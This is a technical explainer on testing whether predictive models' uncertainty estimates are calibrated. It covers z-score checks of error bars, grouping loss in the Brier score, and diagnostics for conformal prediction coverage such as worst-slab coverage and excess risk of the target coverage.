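An analyst with a few thousand new outcomes can often show that a model's uncertainty is wrong for a recognizable kind of input, but no test can confirm that it is right at every input. The method depends on whether the model outputs a standard deviation (an error bar) or a class probability.

### Scaled errors

To check error bars, the analyst divides each error by its stated uncertainty to get a z-score, Z. The mean of Z² should be about 1 over all test cases, within bins of similar stated uncertainty (consistency), and within bins of similar values of each feature (adaptivity).

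Suppose a model gives every case an error bar of 1. Half the cases come from region A, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, and half come from region B, where the standard deviation is 1.28.

| Cases checked | Mean of Z² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | Pass |
| Stated uncertainty of 1 (all cases again) | 1.00 | Pass |
| Region A | 0.36 | Fail: bars 67% too wide |
| Region B | 1.64 | Fail: bars 22% too narrow |

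Checking by feature reveals a problem only if the analyst bins by the right feature or combination of features. For example, a model might state a spread of 1 for every input, while the true spread is 0.6 when two independent, evenly split yes-or-no features agree and 1.28 when they differ. The mean of Z² is then about 1 for both values of each feature, so only bins that combine the two features reveal the problem. Combining more features soon leaves too little data in each bin, since five features with ten bins each make 100,000 cells.

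The synthetic data set with a constant error bar, described earlier, is a poor illustration of this check. Pernot lists it as not adaptive, but the plots of its z-scores against the feature show good adaptivity. Pernot probably drew new errors with constant noise, rather than only replacing the error bars with their root mean square. That replacement would have left the ratio of error variance to mean squared error bar unchanged, but the ratio is 0.98 for the original set and 1.00 for this one.

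Some inputs, such as images or molecular graphs, have no obvious feature to sort by. Pernot suggests binning them by a simple summary of the input, by a model's internal representation of it, or by the predicted value, though binning by predicted value can mislead if that value is correlated with the errors. Pernot also tried random groups but abandoned them because they rarely isolate a local problem and give little information about its cause.

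### Bin size and sampling error

Smaller bins come closer to testing individual inputs, but their results are noisier. For normal errors with correct error bars, Z² has a variance of 2, so its mean over m cases has a standard deviation of √(2/m). This is 0.14 for 100 cases and 0.045 for 1,000. With 100 cases, the mean falls between about 0.72 and 1.28 in 95% of samples, so error bars that are 10% too wide or too narrow will usually pass the test.

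Real errors often don't follow a normal distribution, so Pernot uses bootstrap intervals. The analyst repeatedly resamples the z-scores in a bin, recomputes the mean of Z² each time, and checks whether the 95% interval contains 1. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin, which is enough for a nominal 95% interval to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. Reaching 95% can take 1,000 cases per bin when the errors have heavier tails than normal.

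Even if every error bar is correct, about 5% of the bins should fail, so Pernot reports the share of bins that pass and compares it with 95%. Estimating this share well requires many bins and many cases in each. Pernot compromises by setting the number of bins to the square root of the number of cases, preferably with more than 10,000 cases.

### Error bars for molecules

Pernot applied these checks to predicted atomization energies (the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms) for 13,885 molecules from QM9, a standard data set. The predictions came from a neural network by Busk and colleagues, who had already corrected its error bars by isotonic regression. This method fits a non-decreasing step function that maps each stated uncertainty to a corrected one.

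The mean of Z² over all molecules was 0.96. When Pernot sorted the molecules by stated uncertainty into 100 bins of equal size, 86% of the bins passed, and the failures showed no major trend. Sorting by mass instead lowered the pass rate to 60%, and sorting by the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) lowered it to 62%. For molecules lighter than 120 daltons, the mean of Z² was around 0.5, which corresponds to error bars about 40% too wide. An analysis with different bins gave an estimate of 40% to 80%.

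Pernot reanalysed eight sets of materials predictions by Palmer and colleagues. The published data did not include the features, so Pernot could not check calibration by feature, but checking it by stated uncertainty was enough to find problems. Error bars that were right on average were up to twice as wide as they should have been in some ranges of stated uncertainty.

### Scaling error bars bin by bin

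Multiplying the error bars in a bin by √v, where v is the bin's mean Z², makes that mean exactly 1 on the data used to compute v. Frenkel and Goldberger proposed this correction for bins of stated uncertainty. In *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2023) tested whether it could also fix calibration by feature. The test used the QM9 predictions from before Busk and colleagues' correction, when the error bars were about 1.8 times too wide on average.

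Pernot computed the scaling factors on 10,000 molecules and applied them to the other 13,885. The scores in the table are the average absolute value of ln(mean Z²) over 100 bins, so lower is better. Even perfectly calibrated error bars would not score zero, because of sampling error, and the last row gives their score in simulations.

| Scaling method | By mass, fitting data | By mass, new data | By heteroatoms, new data | By stated uncertainty, new data |
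|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 40 bins of stated uncertainty | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 80 bins of mass | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 20 × 20 bins of both | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Perfect bars | – | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Every method greatly improved the original error bars, mainly by correcting their average size, but no method achieved both goals. Scaling by stated uncertainty did about as well as isotonic regression but did not correct the errors that varied with mass. Scaling by mass nearly removed those errors on the data used for fitting, but on new data it did worse than scaling by stated uncertainty on all three measures.

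Using both variables gave the best scores by feature on new data, but it worsened consistency and produced a mismatch in the average size of the error bars. Each of the 400 cells had only 25 molecules, so the mean of Z² in a cell had a sampling error of at least 0.28 if the errors were normal. The 80 mass bins had 125 molecules each, and their sampling error of about 0.13 seems too small to explain their failure by itself. Pernot notes that many molecules share the same mass, which makes good bins harder to design.

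Pernot concludes that simple corrections after training are unlikely to produce both consistency and adaptivity, and suggests building these goals into training instead. The evidence comes from one model and one data set, and uses two crude summaries to represent each molecule, but it does show that a correction by feature needs testing on data not used to compute it.

### Heavy tails

A few very large errors can dominate a mean of squares. Student's t distributions are bell-shaped like the normal distribution, but their tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. With five degrees of freedom, the sampling error of the mean of Z² is √(8/m), twice the normal value. With four or fewer, the variance of Z² is infinite, so no such formula applies.

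Tails this heavy are common in practice. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, compared two tests of average calibration on nine data sets from chemistry and materials science. One test checks that the mean of Z² is 1, and the other that the mean squared error equals the mean of the squared error bars. The tests led to different conclusions on five of the nine sets and on 19 of 33 further sets.

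The z-score test is the more reliable of the two, because an unusually large error bar makes Z small and so has little effect on the mean of Z². But heavy-tailed errors affect both tests. In simulations with correct error bars and just over two degrees of freedom, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and only about 65% of data sets passed instead of 95%. Conversely, one real data set passed despite a huge mean of Z², because its interval was so wide that it still contained 1.

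Counting the errors that fall within an interval is less sensitive to extreme errors than averaging squares. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, measures the share of errors within 1.96 stated standard deviations. This share should be 95% for a normal distribution, and it is within half a percentage point of that for t distributions with more than three degrees of freedom. The approach fails at other levels, such as one standard deviation, where the expected share depends more on the shape of the tails.

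Of the 33 data sets, 18 passed the counting test, five failed and ten had tails too heavy for a reliable result. Testing the mean of Z² left 16 without a reliable result. When errors are normal, however, counting is less sensitive to miscalibration. In a bin of 139 cases whose error bars are 1.4 times too wide, the mean of Z² is about four standard errors from its target, but the share within 1.96 is only about two and a half standard errors from 95%.

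### Splitting the Brier score

A class probability has no z-score, but the Brier score provides a similar check. Let Y be a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, S the stated probability at an input, and Q the true probability given the features. Let C be the average of Q among all inputs with the same S. We can split the expected Brier score in two steps.

1. At a given input, S and Q are fixed and Y averages Q. The expected value of (S − Y)² is therefore (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q).
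2. Among inputs with the same S, write S − Q as (S − C) + (C − Q). The second part averages zero, so the average of (S − Q)² is (S − C)² plus the variance of Q.

Averaging over all inputs gives

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is the calibration loss, which ordinary calibration checks measure. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same probability to cases with different true probabilities. The third is irreducible noise, which remains even if the model predicts Q exactly.

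Suppose a model gives 80% to a set of patients, half with a true probability of 95% and half with 65%. The average is 80%, so the calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the irreducible noise is (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.35)/2 = 0.1375. These add up to a Brier score of 0.16, the same as if every patient's true probability were 80%. The calibration curve would also be the same, so neither measure can distinguish the two cases.

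*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model predicts 50% for every input, but the true probability is 90% for some inputs and 10% for the rest. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the model is calibrated but has a grouping loss of 0.16. Recalibration cannot reduce this loss, because it changes the probability given to each group of inputs that share a prediction without separating the inputs within the group. It can increase the grouping loss if it gives two groups the same probability.

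### Estimating the grouping loss

The true probability Q is unknown, so nobody can compute the grouping loss directly. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound instead, by splitting the cases that share a stated probability into regions of similar inputs and measuring how much the frequency of yes varies between regions.

1. Sort the cases into bins by stated probability.
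2. Within each bin, use half the data to fit a decision tree that divides the inputs into regions with different outcome frequencies.
3. Use the other half to compute the frequency in each region, and then the variance of these frequencies within each bin.
4. Subtract the variance expected from sampling error alone.
5. Subtract the variance that arises because each bin mixes slightly different stated probabilities.

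The result is a lower bound because it leaves out differences within regions. In the 80% example, suppose the tree puts one patient in five on the wrong side. The two regions then have frequencies of 89% and 71%, and the variance between them is 0.0081, about a third of the true grouping loss. The correction for sampling error matters at this scale because, with many regions of 30 patients each, chance alone would add about 0.005 to the estimate. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected estimate was far too high, while the corrected one was close to the true value if the regions were small enough.

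Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 30,000 unusual renditions of the same kinds of objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, which remained after isotonic recalibration. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident for some images and underconfident for others. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method detected little or no grouping loss.

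BART, a language model trained to recognize five question topics, showed the same pattern. It had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on and no detectable grouping loss on the familiar ones. A low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one, though, because the tree used the networks' internal representations of the inputs. It could only find differences that those representations capture and that a tree can isolate.

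Training a second model to improve on the first can also give a lower bound. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration loss as the improvement in score when a second model corrects each stated probability. If the second model can also use the features, its improvement on fresh data estimates a lower bound on the sum of calibration and grouping loss, because no predictor has a better expected score than Q.

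Reducing the grouping loss raises the same difficulty as scaling error bars by feature. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that smaller leaves help a tree separate cases, which tends to lower the grouping loss, but they also leave fewer cases for estimating each leaf's probability, which tends to raise the calibration loss. Correcting by subgroup can still help. In an example from *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), ordinary recalibration of a language model's confidence increased the estimated grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14. Correcting confidence within subgroups reduced it to 0.0 and improved the Brier score from 20.27 to 18.98 (on the paper's scale), though differences within the subgroups could remain.

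### When grouping loss changes a decision

How much grouping loss matters depends on how people use the probability. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions that depend on whether a probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose that treating a healthy patient does 0.7 units of harm and failing to treat a sick one does 0.3. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 70%.

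A doctor who sees 80% for every patient in the earlier example treats them all. This is the wrong choice for the half whose true probability is 65%, and it raises the average decision loss by 0.05 per patient in that half, or 0.025 per patient overall. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%, so treating everyone would be right and the same grouping loss would not add to the decision loss.

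The true probabilities are unknown, so the paper uses the grouping loss, the threshold and the recalibrated probability to derive upper and lower bounds on this cost. With the costs above, the lower bound is 0.0025 at the 70% threshold and zero at 50%. In experiments on language tasks, the bounds identified cases in which further training was more beneficial than recalibration alone.

### Conditional congruence

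Some models forecast an entire distribution for a numerical outcome. In *Beyond Calibration*, Young, Sinema and colleagues (2024) call such a model conditionally congruent if its forecast equals the true conditional distribution at every input. This is the same requirement as individual calibration for a deterministic forecaster. They also propose the conditional congruence error, which measures how far a model is from meeting this requirement at any chosen input.

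The measure uses kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs or two outcomes are. The analyst draws one simulated outcome from the forecast at each of n test inputs. At a chosen input x, the method gives each test case a weight based on its similarity to x, and then compares the weighted real outcomes with the weighted simulated ones. With one simulated outcome per case, the squared error is

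wᵀ(K − 2L + M)w, where w = (G + nλI)⁻¹g.

Here g holds the similarities between x and the test inputs, and G those among the test inputs. K holds the similarities among real outcomes, M those among simulated outcomes, and L those between real and simulated outcomes. I is the identity matrix, and λ, which is 0.1 in the paper, controls how much the formula smooths the weights. The formula does not use the outcome at x, so the analyst can apply it to new inputs whose outcomes are unknown.

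In one demonstration, X is standard normal and, given X, Y is normal with mean 3X and variance 1. A model that ignores X and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10 is calibrated on average, but the congruence error shows that its forecasts don't match the distribution of Y given X. The congruence error also rose steadily as Young and colleagues blurred images, added noise to outcomes or blended cases. For a model that estimates age from photographs, it was highest for young women and lowest for middle-aged men.

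Young and colleagues report that congruence error broadly agrees with average calibration error, but their results include a clear exception. Of seven models that count people in images, the one with the lowest average congruence error had the worst average calibration. They suspect that their measure of average calibration is biased against models that forecast whole numbers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

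The method assumes that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions, and that the chosen kernel measures similarity in a relevant way. For images, it uses CLIP, a pretrained network, to convert each image into a list of numbers, so any detail that CLIP discards cannot affect the result. Young and colleagues cite a theorem that the true distance is zero at almost every input only if the distributions match at almost every input. The theorem requires kernels that can distinguish any two distributions. The cubic kernel they use to compare images cannot do this, so the theorem does not cover those experiments. It also applies to the true distance, not to an estimate from finite data. In a frozen population, the weights would average over unrelated fixed outcomes, and the estimated error could be small even if the forecast was wrong at every input.

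The congruence error also has no built-in threshold for deciding when to reject a forecast. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) develops a formal test of whether two outcomes have the same conditional distribution, and applies it to calibration by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones among cases with similar forecasts. Matching cases on forecasts tests consistency, so an analyst would have to match them on features to test adaptivity.

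## Checking whether intervals cover equally well for all inputs

For each test case, Z is 1 if the prediction interval contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. The coverage at input x, written p(x), is the probability that Z is 1 at that input. If p(x) equals 1 − α everywhere, misses are equally common for every kind of input, and no feature helps to predict them. If any feature does help to predict misses, coverage varies across inputs.

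Checking coverage then becomes the familiar task of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Most of the checks below count deviations both above and below the target, because coverage above the target means the intervals are wider than necessary.

### Coverage within groups

The simplest check compares coverage between groups of similar inputs. If the true coverage in a group of m cases is 90%, the observed coverage has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/m). This is 3 percentage points for 100 cases, so the observed coverage usually falls between 84% and 96%.

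The coverage gap is the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the target. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) averages this difference over the possible outcomes, such as the kinds of object in a photograph. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts checking coverage across inputs usually form the groups by clustering the features.

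The coverage gap is close to the average miscoverage, E|p(X) − (1 − α)|, if the groups are large, equal in size and made up of nearly identical inputs. Few test sets allow groups that meet all three conditions. Large groups mix inputs with too much coverage and inputs with too little, so the differences cancel, while small groups show gaps due to chance. The table shows the results to expect from perfect 90% intervals, whose true gap is zero.

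| Cases per group | Standard error of coverage | Average gap due to chance | Expected lowest coverage among 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | 4.2 points | 81.0% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 2.4 points | 85.2% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points | 88.5% |

Some analysts set a minimum group size for this reason. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) groups classes by how common they are and requires at least 200 test cases in each group. It also groups prediction sets by size, but requires only 30 test cases in each of those groups.

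The last column shows the bias that comes from searching for the worst group. Many papers report the lowest coverage in any group, and this figure falls below the target even when every group has exactly the right coverage. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) corrects for the bias by computing the shortfall that chance alone would produce. Suppose the worst of ten groups of 100 has 83% coverage and overall coverage is 90%. The shortfall is 7 points, but perfect intervals would show a shortfall of 4.8 points on average, so only about 2 points need another explanation. The paper measures both shortfalls from the method's own overall coverage, because measuring from a 90% target would add 2 points to every group's shortfall for a method that covers 88% of all outcomes.

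Another remedy is to compute confidence bounds that hold simultaneously for every group being considered, so that an analyst can pick out the worst-looking group and still rely on its bound. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this with the bootstrap. Its bounds hold in large samples and can cover a large collection of groups, such as all rectangles in the feature space.

### The worst slab

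Coverage can also be poor in a group that nobody thought to define. *Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) searches for such groups among slabs, which are bands of inputs between two parallel planes. A slab contains the inputs x with a ≤ v·x ≤ b, where v·x is a weighted sum of the features. One slab might contain the patients for whom 0.6 times age plus 0.8 times blood pressure, both in standardized units, is between 1 and 2.

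Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the test cases, where δ is often 10% or 20%. Checking every direction is impossible, so Cauchois and colleagues draw 1,000 at random and find the slab with the lowest coverage in each.

This search covers far more groups than the ten in the table, so its bias can be much larger. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, with high probability, observed and true coverage differ in every slab by at most a constant times

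√(min(d, log|V|) × log n/(δn)),

where d is the number of features, |V| the number of directions and n the number of test cases. The bound is looser when there are more features. When Braun and colleagues simulated perfect coverage, worst-slab coverage fell further below the target as they added features.

Measuring the slab's coverage on fresh data removes the bias. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, search for the worst slab in 25% of the test data and measure its coverage in the other 75%. If the intervals cover every input with probability 1 − α, the second measurement averages 1 − α whichever slab the search chose. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, uses half of the data for each step. Because the search uses fewer cases, it may choose a slab that looked bad only by chance and overlook one with a real problem.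 Romano and colleagues warn that a good result does not imply conditional coverage in general.

Worst-slab coverage also does not penalize overcoverage, as *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) points out. A method can therefore improve its score by widening every interval. To prevent this, *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (2021) reports the difference between worst-slab coverage and overall coverage.

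### Grouping by interval size

For images, slabs of raw pixels mean little. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) instead groups cases by the number of labels in the prediction set and reports the largest difference between any group's coverage and the target. If coverage matched the target at every input, this difference would be zero with enough data.

The check is the prediction-set counterpart of what Pernot calls consistency, and it has the same weakness. The constant-width intervals of basic split conformal prediction pass whenever their overall coverage is right, even if they cover some inputs better than others. Measuring the correlation between coverage and width cannot detect this problem either.

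Groups can also be very small when one set size is rare. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), a standard method gave more than one label to only ten images in a test set, and these prediction sets contained the correct label for six of them. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 26% to 88%. On another set of images, the corresponding group had eight cases and 75% coverage. Its confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%, so those eight cases alone cannot rule out coverage of 95%.

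Grouping by the outcome creates the opposite problem, a false alarm. Even a perfect interval leaves out the most extreme outcomes, so a group containing only those outcomes can have zero coverage.

### Excess risk of the target coverage

Groups and slabs are crude ways to predict Z from the features. Braun and colleagues propose using a modern classifier instead and measuring how much better it predicts Z than the constant 1 − α does. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. To compute it:

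1. Apply the finished intervals to the test cases and record Z for each case.
2. Split the cases at random into, say, five parts.
3. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict the probability of coverage, h(x), from the features.
4. On the part left out, compute a proper score for h(x) and for the constant 1 − α.
5. Subtract the classifier's loss from the constant's loss, and average the difference over all cases.

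The squared score gives the L2 version. By the same algebra that splits the Brier score, the expected result for a classifier h is

E(1 − α − p(X))² − E(h(X) − p(X))².

The first term is the true miscoverage, measured as an average squared distance. The second is the classifier's error, which can only lower the result, so the expected value never exceeds the true miscoverage. Other proper scores also give lower bounds, because no prediction has a lower expected loss than p(x). These bounds apply to the expected value, so an estimate from a finite test set can still be too high by chance.

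The L1 version depends only on whether h(x) is above or below the target. With a 90% target, a case contributes Z − 0.9 if the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, and 0.9 − Z if it predicts below 90%. At an input with 81% coverage, predicting "below" contributes 0.09 on average and predicting "above" contributes −0.09. If the classifier is on the correct side at every input, the average contribution is E|p(X) − 0.9|, the quantity the coverage gap is meant to estimate.

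Suppose the target coverage is 90%, but actual coverage is 99% for half of the inputs and 81% for the rest. The true miscoverage is 0.09 in the L1 version and 0.0081 in the L2 version. A classifier that predicts 95% and 85% still obtains the full L1 value, but its L2 value is 0.0081 − 0.0016 = 0.0065. If a classifier puts one input in five on the wrong side of 90%, its L1 value falls to 0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.054. Braun and colleagues recommend L1 as the default because finding the correct side requires less data than estimating the exact probability.

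Both versions can separate overcoverage from undercoverage. Replacing h(x) with the target wherever h(x) is lower leaves only the overcoverage part, and replacing it wherever h(x) is higher leaves only the undercoverage part. Braun and colleagues tested this on intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input by setting the target to 80%. They found overcoverage of about 0.10 and undercoverage of about zero. ERT can therefore be positive even when coverage does not vary, so it is best read alongside overall coverage. If overall coverage is on target, the true L1 values for overcoverage and undercoverage are equal.

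The method also works with distances other than these two, because any convex function of p(x) that is zero at the target and never negative has a matching proper score. The target can also vary between inputs if an application needs higher coverage for some patients than for others.

### A test with a known answer

Braun and colleagues compared the checks on simulated data with eight independent features, each uniform on [−1, 1]. Only the first feature, X₁, affects the outcome, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 + |X₁| + X₁². Split conformal prediction, calibrated on 3,000 cases, gave the same 90% interval for every input. Its coverage was nearly 100% where X₁ was close to 0 and about 66% where X₁ was −1 or 1. A second set of intervals used the true quantiles, so its coverage was exactly 90% everywhere. The table shows the results for 1,500 test cases.

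| Check | Constant intervals | Perfect intervals | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |
| L2-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Coverage gap | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.9 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.9 |
| Deviation by interval size | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0 |

The true L1 miscoverage of the constant intervals is 0.098, so the L1-ERT estimate is 93% of the true value. Each case contributes ±0.1 or ±0.9 to the estimate, so the standard error is about 0.3/√1,500, or 0.008. The estimate for the constant intervals is about 12 standard errors above zero, and the estimate for the perfect intervals is within one standard error of zero.

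The coverage gap barely distinguished the two. For 1,500 cases, the paper's clustering rule gives about six clusters of 250 cases each. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.015 in groups of that size, close to both results. Six clusters in eight dimensions do little to separate inputs by X₁, and separating positive values from negative ones would not help, because coverage is the same at X₁ and −X₁. But with a single feature, clusters can follow the changes in coverage reasonably well.

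Worst-slab coverage correctly indicated a problem with the constant intervals, but it also indicated one with the perfect intervals, which have none. The constant intervals cover about 72% of cases in the worst slab along X₁ that contains a tenth of the inputs, so the result of 0.740 is roughly right. The 0.790 for the perfect intervals comes from searching for the worst slab, and this bias was still visible with 50,000 test cases. However, the test used Braun and colleagues' definition, which omits the data split that Romano, Sesia and Candès use to correct the bias, so it does not show how well the corrected version would do.

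A simulation in which one feature determines coverage suits tree-based classifiers, which are good at picking out single features. Braun and colleagues also tried a harder pattern, with the standard deviation tripled inside ten narrow bands of X₁ that together contained a fifth of the inputs. With 3,000 test cases, the tree-based classifier LightGBM still found the drops in coverage, but clustering missed them.

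### The choice of classifier

The amount of miscoverage ERT detects depends on the classifier it uses. Braun and colleagues compared seven classifiers on the eight largest regression data sets in TabArena, a benchmark of tabular data. For each data set, they trained a model on 40% of the cases, calibrated constant-width 90% intervals on another 10%, and drew test sets of various sizes from the rest.

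| Classifier | L1-ERT found | L2-ERT found | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv1.1 | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0 (GPU) |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 72.1% | 49.7% | 9.2 (GPU) |
| CatBoost | 70.3% | 49.0% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 66.5% | 30.3% | 3.4 |
| Clusters, as in the coverage gap | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

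The top two are neural networks that take a whole training set as input and predict in one pass. CatBoost and LightGBM build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default because it is fast and finds nearly as much uneven coverage as the best classifiers.

Each percentage is relative to the largest ERT obtained with any classifier at any test size on that data set, not to the true miscoverage, which is unknown for real data. The averages include small test sets, on which every classifier gives lower estimates, so a score of 73% does not mean that the classifier failed to detect 27% of the true miscoverage. The largest estimate could also be well below the true value, or somewhat above it by chance.

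### When the classifier finds nothing

With any classifier, a clearly positive ERT shows that the intervals miss their target coverage for some inputs. A value near zero may only mean that the classifier was too weak or the test set too small.

Logistic regression would detect none of the miscoverage in the simulated data with eight features. It can only predict coverage that rises or falls steadily along some direction, but coverage in these data falls equally on both sides of X₁ = 0. With unlimited data, the best logistic model would ignore X₁ and predict 90% for every input, giving an ERT of zero for intervals whose true miscoverage is 0.098. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses logistic regression to compute ERT and accordingly describes it as a diagnostic for linear patterns, not a certificate.

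Values can also be negative. The paper treats slightly negative values as zero, which is sensible because true miscoverage cannot be negative, but large negative values are a sign of a bad classifier. For one method on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, Braun and colleagues report an L1-ERT of 0.165 but −0.260 with the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. An analyst who computed only the logarithmic version would have found no evidence of a large coverage problem in these prediction sets.

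Trying a stronger classifier is a reasonable response to a null result. But if an analyst tries many classifiers and reports the highest ERT, the bias from searching returns, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the classifier using only the training part of each split. Even the best classifier cannot confirm that coverage is right at every input, since it would find no pattern in a frozen population.

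### Estimating the coverage at each input

The classifier's prediction h(x) estimates the coverage at x, so it can show where the intervals fail. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, base their method on such estimates. They construct the intervals with half of the data and train a classifier on the other half. They then correct the classifier's probabilities by isotonic regression and average the results over five random splits.

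Zhou and colleagues' main measure, the Conditional Validity Index, is the average absolute difference between each input's estimated coverage and the target. It splits into an undercoverage part and an overcoverage part. They also plot the estimated coverages from lowest to highest. The point where the curve crosses the target gives the share of inputs with too little coverage, and the area between the target and the part of the curve below it equals the undercoverage part of the index.

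In one example, constant-width intervals for the number of bicycles rented each hour had close to 90% coverage overall. Estimated coverage was too low in the commuting peaks, when rentals vary most, and observed coverage by hour followed broadly the same pattern. This suggests letting the width vary with the difficulty of the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true coverage. Across four settings, the index ranked nine interval methods in an order similar to the true one, with weighted rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.90. Agreement dropped sharply when they used logistic regression in a nonlinear setting. They suggest using at least about 800 cases for standard regression tasks.

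Errors in the classifier can raise the index, so unlike ERT, it is not a lower bound. If the intervals were perfect but the estimated coverages scattered around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the index would be about 0.024, while L1-ERT on held-out cases would average zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that the index converges to the true average miscoverage if the classifier's largest error at any input shrinks to zero as the data grow. No classifier can guarantee this without some restriction on how coverage varies.

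On nine real data sets, the observed coverage among cases with similar estimated coverage was close to the classifier's estimate, typically within one percentage point on average. This check cannot detect grouping loss, so a classifier that predicted 90% for every input would pass whenever overall coverage was 90%.

Colombo estimates coverage at an input as the share of its k nearest neighbours whose intervals contained the outcome. The variance of these estimates across inputs replaces the unknown coverage variance in the Cantelli bound. When overall coverage equals the target, the true coverage variance is the quantity that L2-ERT bounds from below.

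The number of neighbours is the natural logarithm of the sample size, rounded down, so 1,000 cases give only six neighbours. Even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, the share covered among six neighbours would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Colombo's average estimates of 0.007 to 0.015 could therefore be mostly sampling noise. This noise makes the Cantelli bound more cautious, but averaging over neighbours with different coverage can hide real variation and make the bound too optimistic.

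To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Colombo assumes that the estimated coverage is within some known distance e of the truth at every input. The theorem then adds 2e + e² to the estimated variance, plus an allowance for sampling error. The experiments set both additions to zero. But with six neighbours, every estimate is a multiple of 1/6, so at an input with 95% coverage the error is at least 0.05. For a 95% target, the Markov bound guarantees 75% coverage for 80% of inputs without estimating anything. With an estimated variance of 0.01, the theorem guarantees the same 75% if e is zero, but only 28% if e is 0.05, even before the allowance for sampling error.

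## Measuring calibration directly when outcomes can be repeated

The checks so far use one outcome per input. In some settings, an analyst can draw several outcomes for the same input by asking several people to label the same sentence, asking a language model the same question repeatedly, or rerunning a simulation with the same settings. The share of draws with a given result then estimates the true probability of that result at that input, without using outcomes from similar inputs.

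### How many repeats are needed

Suppose the true probability of a yes at some input is p, and a share p̂ of k independent draws are yes. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/k), which is 0.046 for 100 draws at p = 0.7. The observed share therefore usually falls between 0.61 and 0.79.

Sampling error also inflates the squared gap between the stated probability s and the observed share:

E(s − p̂)² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/k.

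| Draws at the input (k) | Standard error at p = 0.7 | Expected squared gap of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.102 | 0.0105 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.0021 |

The analyst removes the inflation by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) from the squared gap. The divisor is k − 1 because p̂(1 − p̂) averages p(1 − p)(k − 1)/k, slightly below p(1 − p). If a model predicts a probability of 0.8 and 70 of 100 draws are yes, the raw squared gap is 0.01, the correction is 0.0021 and the corrected gap is 0.0079. The corrected gap can be negative at a single input, so it is mainly useful as an average over many inputs.

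Two draws per input are enough for such an average. With k = 2, the corrected gap simplifies to (s − Y₁)(s − Y₂), where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two outcomes coded as 1 or 0. Because the draws are independent, its expected value is (s − p)². Its average over randomly chosen inputs estimates the sum of the calibration loss and the grouping loss. A single outcome per input gives only a lower bound on that sum. This method does not require assuming that similar inputs behave alike, and the average would reveal the errors even in a frozen population.

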